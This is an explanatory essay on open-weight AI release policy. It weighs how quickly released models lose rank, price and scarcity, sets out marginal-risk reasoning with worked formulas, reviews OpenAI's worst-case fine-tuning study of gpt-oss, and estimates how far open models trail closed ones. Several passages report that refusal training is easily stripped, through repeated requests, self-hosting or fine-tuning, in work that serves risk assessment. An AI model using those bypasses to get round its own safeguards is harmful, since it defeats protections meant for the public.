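# How fast capability depreciation changes the marginal risk of releasing model weights

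## What it means for a released model to lose value

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or approved partners control, and everyone else uses it through a service such as a website or an app. A developer can withdraw a closed model at any time but cannot take back a published one. Published models do lose value, usually fast, as other developers release models that are as good or better. This loss of rank, price or scarcity is called capability depreciation. It is hard to settle how much depreciation should count in a decision to publish, partly because the word covers several different losses.

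A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts. Once the model is finished, copying the file of weights costs almost nothing.

That report arranges access to models in seven steps. The first covers models that outsiders could not use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models that people reach through a single application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, and then models that also take requests from other companies' software, such as Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth step, customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5, or train it further for their own needs, while OpenAI kept the weights. With Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, users get the weights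 themselves. The last two steps add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. Most downloadable models come without training code or data, and some, including Llama, carry restrictive licences, though people often call them all "open source". For misuse, the most important change comes when users can download the weights, because their requests no longer have to pass through a machine that someone else supervises.

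### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it. The OpenAI threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The account's activity revealed a well-resourced covert influence campaign, and OpenAI banned the account. If the same person had run a downloaded model on a private machine, OpenAI would not have seen the activity or had an account to ban.

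*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer loses by releasing a model's weights: the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who has access, and withdraw the model. The loss is permanent. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can often reverse it easily. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, seemed harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open-weight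 models it had evaluated. But CAISI added that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open one can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Takedowns do much less to stop motivated ones. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users of Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, responded when it announced a ban on models of real people. They organised an archive on the chat service Discord and moved the models to Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models.

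None of this makes closed models safe. People still get harmful answers from them, thieves could steal their weights, and OpenAI notes in its own report that malicious actors sometimes use several companies' models at different stages of an operation. Developers who release a model's weights give up control that is imperfect but that they could have tightened later, after learning something new about the model.

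Releasing weights also has benefits. A hospital or a law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to a neglected language or a narrow task, and they pay only for computing. No provider can change or retire their copy, which matters to scientists because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits and the risks to the same properties: broad access, easy modification, local use, and the developer's inability to monitor or recall the model. It also identifies limits to the benefits. Some kinds of research require training data as well as weights, and developers of open models generally lack the user feedback that helps improve closed ones.

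Openness can also help defenders. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse a July 2026 hack by OpenAI agents because its questions set off the security filters on closed models. The article also cited Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The right choice may therefore differ from model to model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that opening some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power.

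### Four things a model can lose

Saying that a model has "depreciated" can mean any of four things: it has fallen behind the frontier (the most capable models at a given date), its price has dropped, it is no longer scarce because people can get a substitute (another openly available model that is as useful for the same task), or it has become less able to cause harm. Only the last is a safety improvement in itself, and it does not follow from the others. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway hosted on Hugging Face after its release in 2022, has been around long enough to show this.

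Stable Diffusion v1.5 quickly fell in rank. A note on a surviving copy, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, describes it as "several major generational upgrades behind". Price is harder to trace because the download was always free, but the model's commercial value plainly fell. DeepInfra, a hosting company, now redirects requests for *stable-diffusion-v1-5* to a newer model, citing low usage.

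The fall in price is easier to measure for language models. AISI compared pairs of models, at advertised prices, on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed comparably, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. This is depreciation in the ordinary business sense for a company selling access to the older model, but closer to the opposite for someone with a harmful use in mind, who can now get the same ability on a smaller budget.

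Stable Diffusion 1.5 also lost its scarcity. Its larger successor, SDXL, was free to download, and in August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open model that made better images and that users could customise cheaply. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the main version of Flux was getting 1.1 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, though, was drawing more than 3 million downloads, apparently after Runway had taken down its own copy. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory urged legitimate sites to stop offering old versions of the model, particularly where people used them to make abusive images. Runway removed its page the following August and called this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed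 from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The archive note points to a file identical to the one Runway had uploaded.

The harmful uses persisted too. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, built on several base models, for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. In a hand-labelled sample, 96 per cent of the variants depicted women, and many of the descriptions signalled sexual intent. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer. A later study of the message board 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), attributes 42.4 per cent of the AI "nudification" images it examined to the Stable Diffusion family. That figure includes SDXL, so it cannot all be attributed to version 1.5, but the study came almost four years after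 the family first appeared.

Download counts are a poor measure of harm because most people who downloaded Stable Diffusion used it harmlessly. Only 7.3 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants in the hand-labelled sample were for deepfakes, against 29 per cent of the Flux variants, which suggests that deepfake makers were adopting the newer model. For them, losing access to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2025 would have been a small inconvenience, but the older model's loss of value did not help the people they depicted. Once a model is no longer scarce, its disappearance would prevent little harm, because another can do the same work.

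A newer model can be better in general but worse for one purpose. Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, wrote in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024) that Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained a uniquely high risk for the production of abuse imagery, partly because of what its training data had contained. Newer, more capable models were therefore not full substitutes for that use.

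Language models can now lose their rank and scarcity in weeks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out on 16 June 2026. On 14 August Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, which beat leading American models on one test of finding software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At first only selected security partners could use it. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, ten weeks after it released GLM-5.2. Existing copies of GLM-5.2 were still as capable as they had been in June.

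noze's earlier article on *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that Z.ai said it had built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training that developers apply to a finished base model. The base model beneath GLM-5.2 could therefore support stronger hacking skills than GLM-5.2 had shown at its release. Developing those skills took Z.ai's expertise and computing power, which few people who would misuse the model have. But a test on release day measures only what the model can do then, and later users may find ways to get more from it.

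### Frontier targets and fixed thresholds

A model can easily fall in rank without becoming less dangerous. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, helps explain why by distinguishing two things a policy might target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are best at the time. Someone who wants to know how fast the field is approaching human-level general intelligence has a frontier target and can ignore last year's models. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, wherever the frontier is. Toner's example is the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. A would-be attacker with that aim only needs a model that is good enough, and it remains good enough after better models are released.

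Training the best model of the day costs more and more, so few organisations can do it and governments can hope to keep track of them, but the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine nuclear weapons that needed less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land would be enough. Inspectors would have to search ever more places and would catch less. Toner concludes that society should use the interval before a dangerous ability spreads, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it.

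One objection is that the frontier does matter for misuse, because defenders with the newest models can protect themselves against attackers with older ones. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. Where it does, the threshold is not really fixed, because a model that could break into last year's systems may fail against this year's. The older model would then have depreciated in the sense that matters for safety, but because defenders had improved their own systems, not merely because a newer model ranked higher.

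### Added risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. "Marginal" here means "added", not "small". Kapoor and colleagues give examples of both low and high marginal risk. An open language model adds little risk if it repeats facts about a pathogen that are already on Wikipedia. Image models that users can fine-tune to produce sexual pictures of a particular person introduced a new risk, and the history of Stable Diffusion suggests that this risk was not minor.

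Fast depreciation affects the second half of that subtraction, the world without the release. An open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was close to that position on at least one measure when OpenAI released it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well on a test of practical biological knowledge.

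Z.ai's position in June 2026 was different because GLM-5.2 probably had no open-weight equal when it was released. An equal was likely but not certain to follow, perhaps from Z.ai itself, and nobody knew for certain when. A developer in that position can argue that equal capability will be freely available in a few months, so the harm is coming anyway. That may be right, but until then people face a risk from the release that they would not otherwise have faced yet.

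## Calculating the risk one release adds

To estimate that temporary risk, an analyst has to judge what would have happened without the release. Researchers asked this question about scientific papers before they asked it about model weights. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Shevlane and Dafoe, examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends heavily on what the paper calls counterfactual possession, meaning how much of the same knowledge each side would have obtained anyway. A government that runs disinformation campaigns and already employs capable AI researchers may gain little from a published method.

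*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the idea to publishing models. With ordinary software, attackers would probably find a flaw even if nobody published it, and a patch usually fixes it completely. The paper tentatively concluded that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They based it on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. One of their own examples, hackers using an open model to find flaws in software automatically, shows how the six steps work:

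1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to state-sponsored teams.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, add further layers of protection behind a weak point, and pay outsiders to report flaws.
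4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this work with an open model. Keeping the model closed might not have helped much either, because a request to find a flaw looks the same from a criminal and from a security team.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
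6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models will not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

They judged the marginal risk low on this reasoning. The sixth step is worth rereading now that an open-weight model has beaten leading American models on a test of finding vulnerabilities, because the method's answer can go out of date even if the method is sound.

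Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong. Researchers had also been arguing past one another because they had covered different steps under different assumptions.

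The evidence has improved slowly. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, wrote that the marginal risks of models would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of what the models could do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

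### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is what people can already find with a search engine. In its summary of the framework, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls one MIT study a cautionary tale about leaving out such comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 that did compare language models with the internet. Neither found that the models significantly increased people's access to the information needed for a biological attack.

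That result applied to the models of early 2024. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as able to give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The models had improved much more than the search engine used as the baseline.

Closed models are harder to use as a baseline because the added risk depends on how well their safeguards work. If people can trick a closed model into giving the same help, releasing an open one adds less risk. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is safe. In the gpt-oss study described below, OpenAI's researchers used a version of the closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, meant as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking a closed model or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. An analyst who assumes that closed models have excellent safeguards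 will attribute far more harm to the same open release.

Comparing a new open-weight model with those already available avoids some of this trouble. Anyone can download and modify the older models too, so the comparison doesn't depend on any company's safeguards. But every release raises this baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns developers of open-weight models not to rely on this comparison alone, since each release could look acceptable beside the last one while the total risk kept growing.

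The remaining baseline is open models that do not exist yet. NTIA proposed watching the abilities of leading closed models as an early warning, because open ones would probably match them "within months or years". But nobody can test a future model, and it matters a great deal whether open models catch up in two months or two years.

Of these baselines, search engines and closed models affect how much extra harm a release makes possible each month, while existing and expected open-weight models affect how many months that harm lasts.

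### Adding time to the calculation

Every number in the calculation that follows is illustrative. None is an estimate for a real model.

Suppose that releasing a model causes *h* extra harm each month until a substitute becomes available after *L* months. If two such models in circulation do no more harm than one, the harm from then on is the same as it would have been without the release, so the release adds *h* × *L* in total. For example, if a model lets criminals break into ten more companies a month, and an equally useful one appears after six months, the release adds 60 break-ins.

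Nobody knows *L* in advance. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the chance of a substitute arriving in the next month stays the same, however long people have already waited. If the monthly rate of arrival is λ (lambda), the average wait is 1/λ months, so a rate of 1/24 means an average wait of 24 months. The chance that no substitute has arrived by month *t* is e^(−λt), which falls from 1 towards zero.

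Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the same assumption in a more elaborate model of release decisions. If a release gives someone an ability worth *q*, it adds *q* × e^(−λt) at a later date *t*, where e^(−λt) is the chance that the person would still lack the ability without the release.

Suppose defences also improve steadily from today, whether or not the developer publishes. For instance, companies that make DNA to order might already be introducing checks on their customers. Let the monthly harm fall at a rate δ (delta), so that by month *t* it is *h* × e^(−δt). If defences mature over 12 months, meaning that δ is one-twelfth, the harm falls to 37 per cent of its starting level after one year and 14 per cent after two.

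The total harm after the release is the sum of this shrinking monthly harm over all future months, which comes to *h*/δ, or 12*h*. To find the part that the release added, multiply each month's harm by the chance that no substitute exists yet, and then sum:

added harm = ∫₀^∞ *h* × e^(−δt) × e^(−λt) dt = *h* / (λ + δ)

If substitutes take an average of 24 months to arrive, λ + δ is 1/24 + 1/12, or 1/8, and the release adds 8*h*. Cutting the average wait to six months, so that substitutes arrive four times as fast, raises λ + δ to 1/6 + 1/12, or 1/4, and halves the added harm to 4*h*.

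The total harm after the release is 12*h* in both cases. Without the release, 4*h* of that would have happened if substitutes were slow, and 8*h* if they were fast. The release therefore adds 8*h* in the first case but only 4*h* in the second, because more of the harm would have happened anyway. A developer can correctly report a smaller marginal risk even though the people exposed face the same total harm.

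The speed of substitution matters less when defences improve quickly, because most of the harm is then over before even a fast substitute appears. If defences matured in two months instead of 12, the release would add about 1.8*h* with an average wait of 24 months for a substitute, and 1.5*h* with an average wait of six months.

### Defences that never start, or start late

Some harms have no defence that improves with time. For these, δ is zero and the added harm is *h*/λ, which is 24*h* for the longer average wait and 6*h* for the shorter one. The shorter wait now cuts the added harm by three-quarters instead of half. The total harm has no limit, because harm continues every month with or without the release. Over ten years, the total would reach 120*h* after a release, whatever the speed of substitution.

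Defenders may also wait to act until a dangerous model is available. A company might not fix its software until attackers start using such a model against it. In that case, releasing the model today leads to 12*h* of harm. Withholding it only delays the harm by two years, because the substitute that arrives then leads to the same 12*h*.

| Defences (illustrative) | Added harm, average wait of 24 months | Added harm, average wait of 6 months | Total harm after release |
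|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24*h* | 6*h* | No limit |
| Mature over 12 months, starting today | 8*h* | 4*h* | 12*h* |
| Mature over 12 months, starting when a model is available | 0, but 12*h* comes sooner | 0, but 12*h* comes sooner | 12*h* |

The zeros in the last row depend on counting harm over all future time. With a 24-month average wait, counting only the first year gives about 7.6*h* with the release and 1.9*h* without it. Both ways of counting are correct, so a developer who reports a marginal risk should say what period it covers. Delaying the harm by two years also benefits the people who would have suffered it, even if it arrives in full afterwards.

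Real defences probably fall between the last two rows. Some people prepare for an ability they can see coming, while others wait until it harms them. The case for withholding a model is much stronger if many people prepare in advance.

The formula also treats everyone as waiting for the same substitute, whereas Commey's model gives different people different waits. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights or buy access through an intermediary, while an opportunistic criminal may have no route except a public download. When someone has several independent routes, the rates add, so if one route would take 12 months on average and another 24, the average wait for whichever comes first is eight months.

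In Commey's baseline settings, which were chosen for the model rather than measured, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. With those settings, the expression above shows that after one year a release still adds 39 per cent of the ability's value for the attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders. For opportunists with almost no other route to the ability, it adds nearly all of the value. The average wait can therefore be short even when the people whom withholding would stop most effectively would wait a long time.

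In Commey's model, publishing can be the wrong choice even when sophisticated attackers can find substitutes faster than defenders, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses can outweigh the help to defenders. Each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, comes out best under some set of assumptions.

A substitute that works for one task may not work for another, as the history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. A release could therefore have an *L* of zero for finding software flaws and an *L* of one year for breaking into a network unaided. The calculation also assumes that the release does not itself speed up the arrival of substitutes, but it may well do so.

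### A single catastrophe

Harm from break-ins and scams accumulates month by month, but the gravest worry about open-weight models is a single catastrophe, such as a deliberately started pandemic. Suppose that while a model is available, there is a constant chance *p* each month that someone uses it to cause such a catastrophe. If a substitute arrives after *L* months, the chance of a catastrophe before then is 1 − (1 − *p*)^L, which is almost exactly *p* × *L* when *p* is small. For illustration, a monthly chance of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.06 per cent over six months and 0.24 per cent over 24.

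If *C* is the harm the catastrophe would cause, *p* × *C* can replace *h* in the earlier formulas, as long as *p* stays small. If defences mature over 12 months from today, the total chance of catastrophe after the release is about 0.12 per cent. The release accounts for 0.08 percentage points of that if the average wait is 24 months, and 0.04 percentage points if it is six months.

People can notice and respond to frequent small harms, but a catastrophe may give no warning, so defences that start only after the first damage come too late. A quiet period is also poor evidence that a release was safe. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent a month, a hundred times the figure above, six months would pass without one 94 per cent of the time. A developer could take a very bad risk, see no harm before a rival releases an equal model six months later, and wrongly conclude that the decision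 was sound.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, roughly estimates the harm from open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author guesses that such models would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year and kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The essay puts COVID deaths at about 30 million, and 0.1 per cent of that is only 30,000, so the larger figure must depend on a higher chance or on the possibility of something worse. The author stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are.

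The baseline is a world where nobody publishes models this capable and closed ones have high-quality safeguards. The estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year therefore covers all releases of such models combined. If another developer would publish an equal model six months later, one release would add roughly half the annual figure. If the gap were only ten weeks, as it was between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the release would add about a fifth. The expected deaths would continue at the same rate while such models remained available and defences did not improve.

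The author still thinks that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use them to study how to keep much more powerful AI under control, and the author considers loss of control the larger danger. But the author will not campaign for such releases, because the death toll would be large and the benefit is uncertain.

A reader can accept the estimate of deaths and reject that conclusion, or the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. Depreciation reduces the benefits as well as the harm a release adds, because if an equal open model will arrive in six months, researchers could start the same work then. Each release decision therefore matters less when substitutes arrive quickly, but that doesn't show whether to release the model.

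### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI measured part of this before it published gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI first asked whether someone could train the model further until it reached a fixed threshold, the level of danger OpenAI calls "High" in biology or hacking. OpenAI then asked about marginal risk, specifically whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both questions.

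*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did the tests. Earlier developers of open models had often reported how reliably the released version refused harmful requests, which is of limited use when attackers can remove the refusals. The OpenAI researchers instead imitated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not build one as good from scratch. Their training almost entirely stopped the model from refusing, and they then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

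OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model, o3. It had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a version of gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below the threshold too.

In biology the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. But it still scored below o3 on every internal biology test except a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, where it was a point ahead. The model card, which reports on the release version, puts o3 first on that test too, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the gap as 1.2 percentage points. The model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio,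 a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model.

The comparison with open models was closer. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training. The exception was a new test on laboratory procedures that experts had written down from their own work and that were not available online. Gpt-oss beat all three open models on it, before and after the extra training.

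Extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, and more practice on security puzzles did not fix these general failings. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching public code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

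They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. That was a reasonable reading of the scores. The researchers did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools. Equal treatment would probably have raised the rivals' scores and reduced gpt-oss's advantage, which strengthens the conclusion.

The baseline for gpt-oss's marginal risk changed during the evaluation. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after other companies released them. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so its comparison included only the DeepSeek model, which the retrained gpt-oss generally beat. In OpenAI's later tests, the two newer models were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Their release had therefore lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss before it came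 out, without making gpt-oss itself any safer.

Outside reviewers could check only part of the argument. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Seventeen came from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR thought that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its six most urgent recommendations. The one it counted as unfinished was to set clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore assess the finding that gpt-oss was close to other open models more easily than the finding that it was safe enough in absolute terms.

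Both findings matter because a new model can add almost no risk when it and the existing models are all unacceptably dangerous. Wallace and colleagues make this point and ask developers to also consider absolute risk, in case a series of small advances reaches a dangerous level without any single large step.

Comparing test scores on release day also leaves out how easily people can use a model. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single data-centre graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A rival with the same score that needed much more hardware would not be a full substitute for someone with one such chip. The study treated scores as all that mattered, although it acknowledged that ease of use or further training might set models apart.

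Because later training can bring out new abilities, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training or tools. Later in 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss trained to classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* relies on the earlier worst-case estimate, on the grounds that the new training included no additional biology or hacking data. That is a fair reason to expect similar abilities, but the original study used only simple tools and said that better ones might get more out of the model.

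The study did not estimate when substitutes would arrive. For most of the biology tests this hardly mattered, because a nearly equal model was already available and *L* was close to zero. On the test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss was ahead of every open model in the comparison. To calculate the risk the release added there, OpenAI would have needed to estimate how many months another open model would take to catch up.

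## How many months open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is the time it takes an open-weight model to match a level of ability that a closed model has reached. It is easier to measure than how long each dangerous ability takes to spread, which nobody records. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two months to about eight, and both the lowest and the highest are for the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different tests and counting the months differently.

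### Turning scores into dates

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the days from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test to the release of the open model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for releases since 2024, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was 130 days behind, which puts the matching closed release on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

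Another method measures the time between the first closed model passing a capability threshold and the first open model passing it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an example from CyScenarioBench, a suite of hacking tests. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model released in July, has now done so too. This method suits Toner's fixed-capability targets, but the measured lag depends heavily on where the tester sets the threshold.

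A single test rarely stays useful long enough to track the lag over several years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark, or standard test, is a product of its era, so using one fixed set for all models is a mistake. The best models eventually get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and weak ones get nearly everything wrong on a new one. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one scale.

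CAISI does this with a method that comes from the study of exams. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability *θ* (theta) and each task as an exam question with an unknown difficulty *d*. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *d*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally so that one with many tasks does not dominate. On its published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed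 about 93 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a similar scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Even on one scale, the lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because an open model usually falls between two closed ones. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released that April, had 151.6. It fell between two closed models, GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, with 153.5. The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5's release, but five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro's.

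### Looking back and looking forward

These lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago closed models first had the abilities of today's best open models. A forward-looking lag measures how long today's best closed models will stay ahead of every open one. For o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, the forward-looking lag was 130 days in September 2024, though nobody could know it then, and the backward-looking lag was 130 days in January 2025.

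The backward and forward lags can differ greatly on any one date if progress is uneven. Suppose open models now match the closed models of four months ago, but last month a closed developer made a breakthrough that others will need nine months to copy. The backward lag is four months and the forward lag is nine. When AISI estimated the lag in hacking, it cautioned that open models had kept up with fast progress through February 2026, but that this did not show whether they would repeat the larger jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

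Averaging past forward lags only partly solves the problem, because the average leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet. These include the ones open developers are taking longest to match, so the average is too short.

A backward lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Raschka put it at 93 days behind. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over all days.

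### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months and eight points. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. When they replaced this generous rule with one that required the open model's score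 to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. That two-month difference is twice the increase between the two studies, from three months to four.

In May 2026, CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, across tests of hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own reported results put it level with closed models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to produce a large gap. Its estimate compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, but the leading open models have mostly been Chinese and the leading closed ones mostly American.

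GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. The drop in the lag from eight months to six may reflect real progress by open developers, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Other general estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months, using outside data. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that estimates of six to 12 months had reassured American policymakers until Kimi K3 appeared in July and beat the leading American models in a ranking for front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, still judged the model at least four months behind overall, and more likely six.

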